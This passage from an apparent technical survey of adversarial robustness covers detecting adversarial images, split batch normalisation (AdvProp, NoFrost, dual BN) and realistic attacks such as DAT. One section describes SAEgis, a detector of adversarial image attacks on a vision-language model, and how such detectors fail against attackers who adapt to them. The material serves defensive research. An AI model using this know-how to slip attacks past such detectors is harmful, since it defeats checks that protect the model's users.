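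Attacked embeddings can differ from clean ones in how spread out they are. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compared penultimate-layer embeddings from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) values of clean and attacked batches largely overlapped, but their variances were clearly different. On batches of ten PGD images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, an MMD test flagged 29.2% of batches and a variance test flagged 100%. Both tests were designed to flag no more than 5% of clean batches.

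Even a perfect detection rate on batches is weak evidence that single adversarial images can be told apart from clean ones, because small differences add up across a batch. If the overlap for one image is o, the overlap for a batch of ten independent images is at least o¹⁰. A test with 5% false alarms and no misses therefore shows only that o¹⁰ ≤ 0.05, or o ≤ 0.74. When four-fifths of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the variance test's detection rate fell to 77.8%, and the MMD test's rate was 5.2%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

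### Neighbour labels from layer to layer

When an attack makes a network classify a picture of a truck as a bird, the change from truck to bird happens somewhere inside the network. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) looked for this change by finding the 75 training images nearest to the input at every layer. A label's "nonconformity" is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. The method predicts the label with the lowest nonconformity and reports the prediction's "credibility", which is the share of held-out clean images whose nonconformity is at least as high as the prediction's.

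Suppose a network has three layers and the method uses five neighbours in each. An adversarial image of a truck has five truck neighbours in the first layer, three trucks and two birds in the second, and five birds in the third. The nonconformity of a label is the number of neighbours with a different label, so "bird" scores 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 and "truck" scores 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. The method correctly answers "truck", which has the lower score. If only 6 of 750 held-out clean images score 7 or more, the credibility is 0.8%, which marks the input as suspicious.

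On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this approach raised accuracy from 4.7% to 80.5% under an attack that makes the smallest change it can, but only from 4.7% to 17.9% under a repeated-step attack. This fits Pócoš and colleagues' finding that minimal-change attacks often leave an image among neighbours of its true class, even in late layers. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (90.6% to 90.9%), but these figures do not count low-credibility images as rejected.

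### A 2026 detector for vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector called SAEgis on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that rewrites each embedding as 64 active features out of a possible 32,768. The autoencoder learns only to reconstruct embeddings from 500,000 ordinary training samples.

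SAEgis needs attacked images to choose its features. It compares 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and keeps the 256 features whose activation rises most under attack. The model splits each image into small pieces called tokens. The score N(x) is the average number of these 256 features active per token.

SAEgis sets its threshold using only clean images. It computes N(x) for another 100 of them and takes the 98th percentile of their scores, for a target false-positive rate of 2%. It flags any image that scores above the threshold.

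The tests used three attacks and three image collections, two general and one medical, with 100 clean and 100 attacked images in each test. The strongest version averages the scores from three layers. The ranges in the table cover the three attacks, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Images used for set-up | Test images | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
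|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 (general) | NIPS17 | 0–1% | 100% |
| LLaVA (general) | LLaVA | 2% | 99–100% |
| Medical | Medical | 2–5% | 91–92% |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 1% | 90–93% |
| LLaVA | Medical | 2–13% | 91–97% |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 3–22% | 100% |
| Medical | LLaVA | 2–16% | 99–100% |

On NIPS17 the two error rates add up to at most 1%, so clean and attacked embeddings from these three layers hardly overlap, though the test set is small. This separation does not depend on sparse features. A simpler detector, which compares the original embeddings with the average clean and average attacked embeddings, did about as well when the set-up and test images came from the same collection. It generalised much worse, and one single-layer version set up on medical images flagged every clean LLaVA image as attacked.

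The 2% target fails when the clean images differ from those used for set-up. In one test, a single-layer SAEgis was set up on LLaVA images and tested on medical images. Clean medical images activated more of the chosen features than the LLaVA images had, and the detector flagged 41% of these clean medical images. Its score therefore reflects the type of image as well as whether the image has been attacked.

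### Why the results depend on the attack

A detection score that is high for one attack can be low for another. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on one-step attacks using dropout uncertainty, which measures how much a network's output varies when random units are switched off. One-step attacks tend to raise this uncertainty, but an attack that continues far past the decision boundary usually lowers it, because the network becomes consistently confident in the wrong answer. On images from such an attack, the detector's AUC was 2.65%, far worse than guessing, because it scored nearly all of them as less suspicious than unattacked images.

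LID did better in the same test, at 91.6%. But *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective on adversarial images made with a different network.

SAEgis had a similar problem in its single-layer version, which reads the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model. With features chosen for an older attack, it caught only 35% of NIPS17 images from a newer one, and clean and attacked scores were so mixed that no threshold could have separated them. With features chosen for the newer attack from the same layer, it caught 95%, with one false positive in 100, so the embeddings were separable even though the first set of scores overlapped. Features from the first block of the image encoder carried over to the newer attack much better, with 91% detection and no false positives.

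Separation found for one attack also need not hold for an attacker who optimises against the detector as well as the classifier.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector that is robust up to a budget ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. If the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of that input. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any input it finds is within ε of the original, so the label must be correct. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the theorem gives a further reason for caution because it can be used to check published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than any known at the time.

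### False positives as a loss of clean accuracy

A false positive is a clean input that falls on the adversarial side of the detector's threshold. If a system rejects the inputs it flags, false positives get no answer, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Tramèr therefore counts a rejected clean input as an error. With this definition, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy that theorists have proved for some classification tasks also applies to detectors.

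How much accuracy the system loses depends on which inputs it rejects. The normally trained ResNet-18 has 93.02% clean accuracy. If a detector flags a random 5% of clean images, accuracy falls to 88.4%. It falls to 88.0% if the classifier would have labeled all the flagged images correctly, and does not fall if the classifier would have labeled them all incorrectly. Even the largest of these losses is smaller than the average loss Bunzel found for adversarial training.

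Grosse and colleagues found a related drop in clean accuracy when they retrained networks with an extra "adversarial" class. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8% on clean MNIST digits, and from about 95.4% to 93.4% on a set of medical data. Retraining also changed the classifier, so false positives may not explain the whole loss.

Some clean inputs are flagged repeatedly. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) trained ten detectors to tell simulated particle collisions from adversarially altered ones, using measured properties of the collisions rather than embeddings. If every clean event had the same chance of being flagged by each detector, the number of flags per event would follow a binomial distribution. With a 5% chance, for instance, about 10 events in 1,000 would be flagged by exactly three detectors. In a task that involved separating two kinds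 of particle jet, significantly more events than expected were flagged by two, three or four detectors.

This suggests that some clean events resemble adversarial ones in a way that retraining does not remove. The resemblance may not be close, since the excess was among events that most of the detectors accepted.

The same paper shows the overlap in a two-dimensional example. Clean "signal" events form a cluster at the centre of a ring of "background" events, and the attack moves background events into the cluster. A detector cut the share of attacked events that fooled the classifier from 35.4% to 15.3%, but it also flagged 21.2% of clean events. Many of the remaining attacked events lay well inside the signal cluster, so catching them would have meant rejecting many more clean signal events.

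## Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

Xie and Yuille (2019) argued in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, and that networks suffer because batch normalisation, a common type of layer, normalises them as if they came from one. This is nearly the opposite of the label-conflict argument, in which clean accuracy falls because attacked trucks and clean birds lie in the same place in embedding space. Clean and adversarial images do often produce measurably different activations, which is why detectors work.

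### One mean for two populations

A batch normalisation layer rescales each channel, which is one of the features that a layer computes across the whole image. It turns an activation x into

> y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of training images. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β. At test time the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training, so the result for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

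Suppose a channel's activations have mean 0 for clean images and mean 4 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. (Real gaps are usually much smaller.) A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 2 and variance 1 + 2² = 5, so σ is 2.24. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer's output is:

| Statistics | Clean: mean, spread | Adversarial: mean, spread | Clean values above 0 | Adversarial values above 0 |
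|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.89, 0.45 | +0.89, 0.45 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Separate | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 50% | 50% |

Many networks set negative values to zero after this step, so with shared statistics the channel would carry almost no information about clean images. No single offset would centre both groups on zero, because an offset of 0.89 would centre the clean values but push the adversarial ones up to 1.79, making nearly all of them positive.

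Training only on adversarial images avoids the mixture, but the network then applies statistics saved from adversarial images to clean test images. In the example, the clean values would lie on average four standard deviations below the saved mean, and only about 3 in 100,000 would be positive after normalisation.

### Two sets of layers in one network

Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet with an attack budget of 16/255. The attacks targeted a random wrong class and used 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing. When each batch held both clean images and their attacked copies, robust accuracy was 20.9%. Removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%.

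They then put the clean images back but gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Both kinds of image passed through the same convolutional filters. In a further test, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image.

| Training images | Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
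|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | Batch, shared | – | 20.9% |
| Both | Batch, separate: clean branch | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Batch, separate: adversarial branch | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Both | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

With separate normalisation layers, clean training images no longer spoiled robustness, and the clean branch was as accurate as a normally trained network. But neither branch was both accurate and robust. The adversarial branch classified only 64.4% of clean images correctly, about two points more than the network trained only on adversarial images.

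In another experiment, they took the network trained only on adversarial images and retuned just its batch normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, almost two-thirds of the way back to 78.9%, so the filters had evidently kept most of the information needed to classify clean images. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of retuning the statistics from that of retuning the scales and offsets.

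The reverse, retuning the batch normalisation layers of a normally trained network on adversarial images, left robust accuracy at 0%. But *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) reports some robustness on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset, from adversarially fine-tuning only these layers.

### AdvProp's gains on clean images

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used the same design to raise clean accuracy. Its method, AdvProp, generates adversarial copies of each batch using an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. It passes these copies through the auxiliary layers and the clean images through the main ones, and minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, it discards the auxiliary layers.

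On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, mixed training with shared layers made every ResNet worse on clean images and AdvProp made every one better:

| Network | Normal training | Mixed, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network, went from 84.5% to 85.2%. The larger B8 went from 84.8% to 85.5%, a record at the time for a network trained without extra data.

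Separate layers account for little of the B7 result, because mixed training with shared layers already reached 85.1%. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks can represent both kinds of image together. As evidence, they ran clean images through both branches and found that the main branch was more accurate than the auxiliary one by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and by 1.9 points in B7. They take this gap to measure the mismatch between the two distributions, but the branches also differ in their scales and offsets, so the gap may only show that the branches have learned to do different things.

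AdvProp's gains also don't remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because it keeps only the clean branch. In later experiments with the same kind of split, clean branches had almost no robustness.

### Removing batch normalisation

If mixed statistics are the problem, a network without batch normalisation shouldn't have it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*. Their method, NoFrost, trains a version of ResNet that standardises its weights instead of its activations, using clean and adversarial images together.

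To illustrate the supposed mismatch, they trained one ResNet-26 on clean ImageNet images and another on adversarial ones, then plotted the running mean and variance of every channel in the fifteenth layer. The two sets of points are clearly different, but the networks have different weights, which could produce different statistics even on the same images.

The accuracy figures are more impressive. The budget is 8/255, and the AutoAttack column uses a faster version with two attacks.

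| ResNet-50 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Mixed training, batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost lost two points of clean accuracy, compared with almost 17 for the network with batch normalisation. In a separate comparison on ResNet-26, Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which computes a mean and variance for each image and so cannot mix the statistics of clean and adversarial images. This raised clean accuracy from 52.65% to 56.78%, while NoFrost reached 70.13%. If mixed statistics caused most of the loss, instance normalisation should have recovered most of it. The rest of NoFrost's gain probably comes from other properties of the normaliser-free network.

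NoFrost's clean accuracy on ResNet-50 was 69.87% at a budget of 2/255 and 66.05% at 4/255, both lower than at 8/255. A larger budget normally lowers clean accuracy, so these runs may have used different training settings.

### Shared statistics, separate scales and offsets

Separate batch normalisation layers give clean and adversarial images their own statistics, μ and σ, and their own learned weights, γ and β. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) studied the effects of these separately in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

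When clean and adversarial images shared the same normalisation layers, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. With fully separate normalisation layers, it was above 34%. Networks with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets matched the robust accuracy of those with fully separate layers, and their clean accuracy was similarly high.

This shows that separate statistics are unnecessary, but the two distributions may still differ, because a separate scale and offset can have the same effect as a separate mean and standard deviation. In the example above, the shared statistics were μ = 2 and σ = 2.24. With γ = 2.24 for both groups, an offset of +2 for clean images and −2 for adversarial ones gives each group a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, exactly as separate statistics would. In general, for any fixed μ and σ, the layer can only scale and shift its input, and γ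 and β alone can produce any scaling and shift.

Results with other kinds of normalisation are harder to explain by the two-distribution account. Layer normalisation and group normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so the statistics never mix clean and adversarial images. Yet Rebuffi and colleagues found that networks with these layers matched the robustness of the split network only when clean and adversarial images had separate scales and offsets. This contradicts Xie and Yuille's good result with group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which can aim at any wrong class instead of one chosen at random.

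In ViT-B16, a vision transformer, they used separate classification tokens for clean and adversarial images and shared all other parameters. A classification token is a learned vector that the network receives along with the image patches. The second token adds 768 parameters to a network with 86 million.

| ViT-B16 on ImageNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
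| Mixed, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Two tokens, clean token in use | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Two tokens, adversarial token in use | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Swapping one token changes clean accuracy by almost six points and robust accuracy by almost fifty, with no change to any normalisation layer. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory of why so few parameters make such a difference. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (*Robustness Tokens*, 2025) made already trained vision transformers more robust by tuning only a few extra private tokens, while keeping the models' performance on other tasks.

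### How much the statistics still matter

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also tested the missing combination, separate statistics with shared scales and offsets. The tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Separate parts | Branch in use | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
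| None | – | 88.06% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 0.48% |
| Both | Adversarial | 82.77% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 23.14% |
| Both | Clean | 94.91% | 0.10% | 94.18% | 0.00% |
| Scales and offsets | Adversarial | 81.86% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 23.43% |
| Scales and offsets | Clean | 94.74% | 0.04% | 94.30% | 0.00% |
| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.49% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 10.64% |
| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% | 42.95% | 86.35% | 0.00% |

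At 16/255, separate scales and offsets account for nearly all of the effect of separate normalisation. At 8/255, separate statistics also seem to matter. With separate statistics alone, the clean branch classified 89.22% of clean images correctly and was still 42.95% robust, arguably the best compromise in the table. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *Robust Alignment* had about six points less clean accuracy and about four points more robustness, though the code differs.

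Some other results also suggest that mixed statistics play a role. When Zhang and colleagues shared all parameters at 16/255, robust accuracy was 0.48% with batch normalisation but 11.80% with layer normalisation and 14.50% with group normalisation. It was only 1.20% with instance normalisation, so avoiding mixed statistics is not always enough. *DAJAT*, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), uses separate batch normalisation for simple and complex image augmentations. Separating either the statistics or the scales and offsets worked, and separating both worked best.

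The evidence that the statistics differ much is weaker than it looked. Xie and Yuille plotted the running means and variances of 20 channels and found clear differences between the clean and adversarial branches, with larger values for adversarial images. But each branch had its own scales and offsets in the earlier layers, so even the same image would have produced different activations in the two branches. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics for both kinds of image with the same scales and offsets, and the gap nearly vanished. In a normally trained network, random noise of the same size as the attack shifted the statistics about as much as the attack did. At 16/255, the noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero.

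Adversarial images can have similar statistics to clean images and still lie in the wrong class's region of embedding space. If an attack moved every truck to where the birds were and every bird to where the trucks were, the mean and variance of each channel over the batch would stay exactly the same, but the network would misclassify every image. The small gap in statistics is therefore evidence against the two-distribution explanation, but not against wrong-class overlap.

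Recent papers still give this explanation. *SOLAR* (2025) justifies its two sets of batch normalisation layers by the mismatch between clean and adversarial inputs, and *DisCoPatch* (2025) repeats the claim that this mismatch hampers batch normalisation. AR-AT, a method that pulls adversarial embeddings onto clean ones, also uses separate batch normalisation layers for the two kinds of input.

### One embedding with two classifiers

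Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives a network two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, that require different functions, and that any small set of separate parameters lets the network switch between them. To test this, they went back to a single set of batch normalisation layers and instead duplicated the final linear layer, with one copy for clean images and one for adversarial images. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

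The copy trained on clean images reached 91.43% clean accuracy and 1.30% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The copy trained on adversarial images reached 60.72% and 16.50%.

Everything before the last layer is shared, so a clean test image has the same embedding whichever copy of the last layer classifies it. A flat boundary can sort those embeddings with 91% accuracy, so clean trucks and clean birds do not overlap much. Accuracy is 31 points lower with the second classifier because it puts its boundaries elsewhere. The label-conflict argument predicts this, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure where the attacked images lay. The result also may not carry over to a network trained only on adversarial images, because its embedding was never trained for use with a clean classifier.

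Mixed training also produced robustness in a network without separate layers when the loss penalised differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked copy. Clean accuracy was 68.86% and robust accuracy 23.60%, both higher than for the adversarial branch of the network with separate layers. Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch evidently does not prevent robustness if the loss forces the two tasks to agree. However, clean accuracy was still about 25 points lower than without the penalty.

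### Transformers and other networks without batch statistics

Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which does not depend on batch statistics. If batch statistics are the main reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, these models should lose little. Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B16 lost 5.8 points. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 lost 16.6 points, but its perturbation budget was four times as large, so the comparison is weak evidence about normalisation.

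Larger and newer networks also lose clean accuracy when adversarially trained. Bunzel lists 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for a version of Swin-L, a large transformer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 78.8% clean accuracy and about 60% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that uses layer normalisation. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in both cases. ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B16, yet its clean accuracy is almost four percentage points below that of the normally trained ViT-B16.

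Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced all the normalisation layers in transformers with the function tanh(αx), where α is a learned number, and matched or exceeded the original performance. Adversarial training of such a network would test the role of normalisation again, in a different architecture from NoFrost's.

### Choosing a branch at test time

A network with two branches has to use one of them for each test image, but test images aren't labelled as clean or adversarial. Always using the clean branch gives up robustness, and always using the adversarial branch gives up clean accuracy. Choosing a branch for each image requires a detector, which has the usual weaknesses against an attacker who knows about it.

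Averaging the outputs of the two branches avoids having to choose one for each image, but it brings back the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Wang and colleagues ran each image through both branches of a ResNet-26 and took a weighted average of the class scores. With all the weight on the clean branch, clean accuracy was 69.71% and robustness to a stronger variant of PGD was zero. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial branch, clean accuracy was 57.08% and robustness was 6.27%. NoFrost, which removes batch normalisation and so has no branches, reached 70.13% and 6.34%. However, Rebuffi and colleagues caution that removing batch normalisation weakens robustness against stronger attacks.

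Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the two classification tokens in ViT-B16, which requires only one pass through the network. In their best version, clean accuracy was 83.76% with the clean token, 81.49% with an equal mixture and 78.25% with the adversarial token. Robustness rose as clean accuracy fell. Averaging works here because the two modes share nearly all their weights. When the researchers averaged the weights of two separately trained transformers, mixing 10% of the normal network into the robust one cut clean accuracy from 76.88% to 28.72%.

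*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) relies on confidence instead. It trains one branch on adversarial inputs and another on clean ones, on the principle that each is more confident about the kind of input it was trained on. But an attacker with access to both branches could try to make the clean branch confident in a wrong answer, as attacks that continue far past the decision boundary tend to do.

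## Adversarial examples made to resemble clean data

Instead of giving a network extra parameters for adversarial images, as separate normalisation layers do, one can change the attack so that it produces only images that resemble clean ones. In most experiments, training on these images lowers clean accuracy less than training on PGD images does, and clean accuracy often rises. This suggests that closeness to clean data is not itself the problem, since if it were, training on these images should lower clean accuracy more.

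### Attacks along the surface of realistic images

Realistic images are a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and researchers often picture them as a thin surface, or "manifold", in that space. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary attacks leave this surface. They generated a dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could search for the point on the surface nearest to an attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle.

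They then attacked along the surface. A generator, dec, turns a short code z into an image, and the attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

> maximise ℓ( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) over ζ, with no entry of ζ larger than η

The attack keeps the class fixed, so an altered "A" should still be an "A". Training on the altered letters clearly raised clean accuracy on FONTS, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on handwritten characters and faded on pictures of clothing, where the learned generators fitted the data less well. Adversarially chosen shifts and rotations, which need no generator, restored the gain and worked better than random ones.

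Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on FONTS, but training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data made up for the loss. Stutz and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks force the network to learn noise patterns in addition to the task.

### Images rewritten as visual words

*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended realistic attacks to ImageNet. Its method, discrete adversarial training (DAT), uses a pretrained network called VQGAN, which has a codebook of 16,384 "visual words", each a list of four numbers. VQGAN encodes an image as a grid with one cell for every 8 × 8 pixels, replaces each cell with the nearest visual word, and decodes the grid back into an image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, is encoded as 784 words.

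With Q for this whole process, each training step runs as follows:

1. Rebuild the image: x̂ = Q(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at x̂ and multiply it by α = 0.1 to get a perturbation δ.
3. Add δ to the original image and rebuild the result: x′ = Q(x + δ).
4. Train the classifier on x′ with the original label.

Picking the nearest visual word has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which word is nearest. DAT therefore uses the gradient at x̂ as if it were the gradient at x. It sets no limit on δ, but only 3.8% of the visual words change, or about 30 out of 784. At test time, the classifier receives ordinary images, and VQGAN is not used.

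Mao and colleagues measured how close adversarial images were to clean ones in two ways. For 1,000 batches of images, they recorded the means and variances in the last batch normalisation layer of a ResNet-50, then correlated the clean values with the adversarial ones. For DAT images the correlations peaked at about 0.95, higher than for ordinary adversarial images. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of images in another network's embedding and is lower when the sets are closer. The FID from clean images was 14.65 for DAT images and 65.18 for ordinary adversarial ones.

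Both measures ignore class, so neither would detect an attack that made trucks and birds swap places.

The clean accuracy of DAT compares very well with that of ordinary adversarial training:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.13% |
| Adversarial training, 0.5/255 | 73.73% |
| Adversarial training, 1/255 | 72.05% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 63.86% |
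| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.53% |
| DAT | 76.52% |

This comparison leaves out accuracy under attack, where ordinary adversarial training should do best. DAT raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 12.19% to 30.66%, but one-step attacks are weak. It also helped against AutoAttack, in tests with perturbations of at most 1/255.

Adversarial examples don't have to be close to clean data to improve clean accuracy. AdvProp, which uses ordinary pixel attacks, reached 77.59% on the same network. On a vision transformer, DAT raised clean accuracy from 79.91% to 81.46%, but a method that perturbs pixels at several scales reached 81.68%.

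### How much of the gain comes from the attack

Training on reconstructed images is a form of data augmentation even without an attack. Mao and colleagues checked this by leaving out the attack, and by randomly swapping the same share of visual words as the attack does.

| Training images | Words changed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 76.13% | 12.19% |
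| Rebuilt only | 0% | 76.38% | 23.94% |
| Random swaps | 3.8% | 76.47% | 29.01% |
| DAT, α = 0.1 | 3.8% | 76.52% | 30.66% |
| DAT, α = 0.2 | 7% | 75.93% | 34.47% |
| DAT, α = 0.4 | 13% | 74.28% | 36.20% |

Random swaps account for 0.34 of the 0.39 points gained. The attack adds the other 0.05, which is 25 of the 50,000 validation images and could easily be chance. The clean gain on this network therefore comes almost entirely from data augmentation. The usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness returned at larger values of α.

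Another experiment is better evidence that closeness matters. Mao and colleagues compared discretisers that rebuild images more or less faithfully. Clean accuracy was 76.52% with the best VQGAN (FID 1.14), 75.65% and 75.88% with two less faithful versions (FID about 5), and 75.23% with the discretiser from the image generator DALL-E (FID 32.01). Accuracy under the one-step attack stayed between 30.1% and 30.7% with all four. But a poor discretiser also loses detail, which could lower clean accuracy even without any attack.

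### Two kinds of generated image

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of making adversarial images with a generator. The older method, by Song and colleagues, searches for generated images that fool the target classifier while a second classifier, built into the generator, still recognises the intended class. The paper's own method starts from an image made by StyleGAN, a stronger generator, and adjusts the variables that control the image's style and fine detail. For training, Poursaeed and colleagues kept only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps.

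| Method | Test images | Clean accuracy before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | −1.3 |
| Song | SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | −1.4 |
| Song | CelebA (faces) | 98.0% | 96.9% | −1.1 |
| StyleGAN | LSUN (scenes) | 88.9% | 89.5% | +0.6 |
| StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ (faces) | 95.7% | 96.2% | +0.5 |
| StyleGAN | CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | +0.4 |

To explain the difference, Poursaeed and colleagues used a pretrained network to embed real faces and both kinds of adversarial face. The StyleGAN faces mixed with the real ones, while Song's were more separate. The evidence is a t-SNE plot, which can make separate groups look mixed. The plot also shows only whether each face is real or adversarial, not its class. The two methods used different generators, datasets and classifiers as well. Poursaeed and colleagues partly attribute the accuracy loss to the poorer quality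 of Song's images, which could also explain why those images were more separate from the real ones.

A test with human judges is more convincing. For 99.2% of the attacked StyleGAN images, at least two of three judges chose the intended class, so the attack rarely changed what the picture showed. Judges took 74.3% of the images with altered detail and 70.8% of those with altered style for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images.

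The main comparison doesn't include a network trained on extra non-adversarial StyleGAN images, so data augmentation could again explain gains of about half a point. The method also protected less against PGD than training on PGD images did. Accuracy under that attack on LSUN was 39.4%, compared with 56.7% for the PGD-trained network, though that network's clean accuracy was only 81.2%.

*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) found a much larger benefit for a different task, detecting AI-generated images. Training a detector with adversarial examples made by altering a generator's latent input raised its average score from 79.19 to 94.63. Pixel attacks also raised the score, but by much less. These scores measure how well the detector generalises, so they are not directly comparable with clean accuracy on familiar images.

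### Why adversarial training helps text classifiers

Mao and colleagues took the idea for DAT from language processing, where adversarial training often improves clean results. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced the best-known version. A text classifier first looks up a vector for each word, the word embedding. Their attack shifts these vectors by

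> r = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the word embeddings in the text. The classifier trains on both the clean and the shifted versions.

In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment and added an attack that shifts each word only in the directions of its ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. The table gives error rates on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

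| Training | Miyato and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.39% | 7.05% |
| Random shifts | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Adversarial shifts, any direction | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| Adversarial shifts towards real words | – | 6.08% |

Unlike in DAT, most of the gain comes from choosing the shifts adversarially rather than at random. An average review has 239 words, each embedded as 256 numbers, which gives about 61,000 dimensions. With that many dimensions, typically only about 0.4% of a random shift's length lies along the gradient, so random shifts hardly raise the loss.

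The adversarial shifts help mainly by reducing overfitting, since IMDB has only 25,000 labelled training reviews. They also change the word embeddings. Pretraining on ordinary text places "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences. Adversarial training moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth and increased the cosine distance between them from 0.361 to 0.463. The network had to separate these words so that a small shift could not reverse the meaning of a review.

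There was less room for improvement on DBpedia, a topic classification task with 560,000 training texts and error rates already below 1%. Miyato and colleagues cut the error rate from 0.90% to 0.79%, and Sato and colleagues cut it only from 0.94% to 0.92%.

### Is it because text is discrete?

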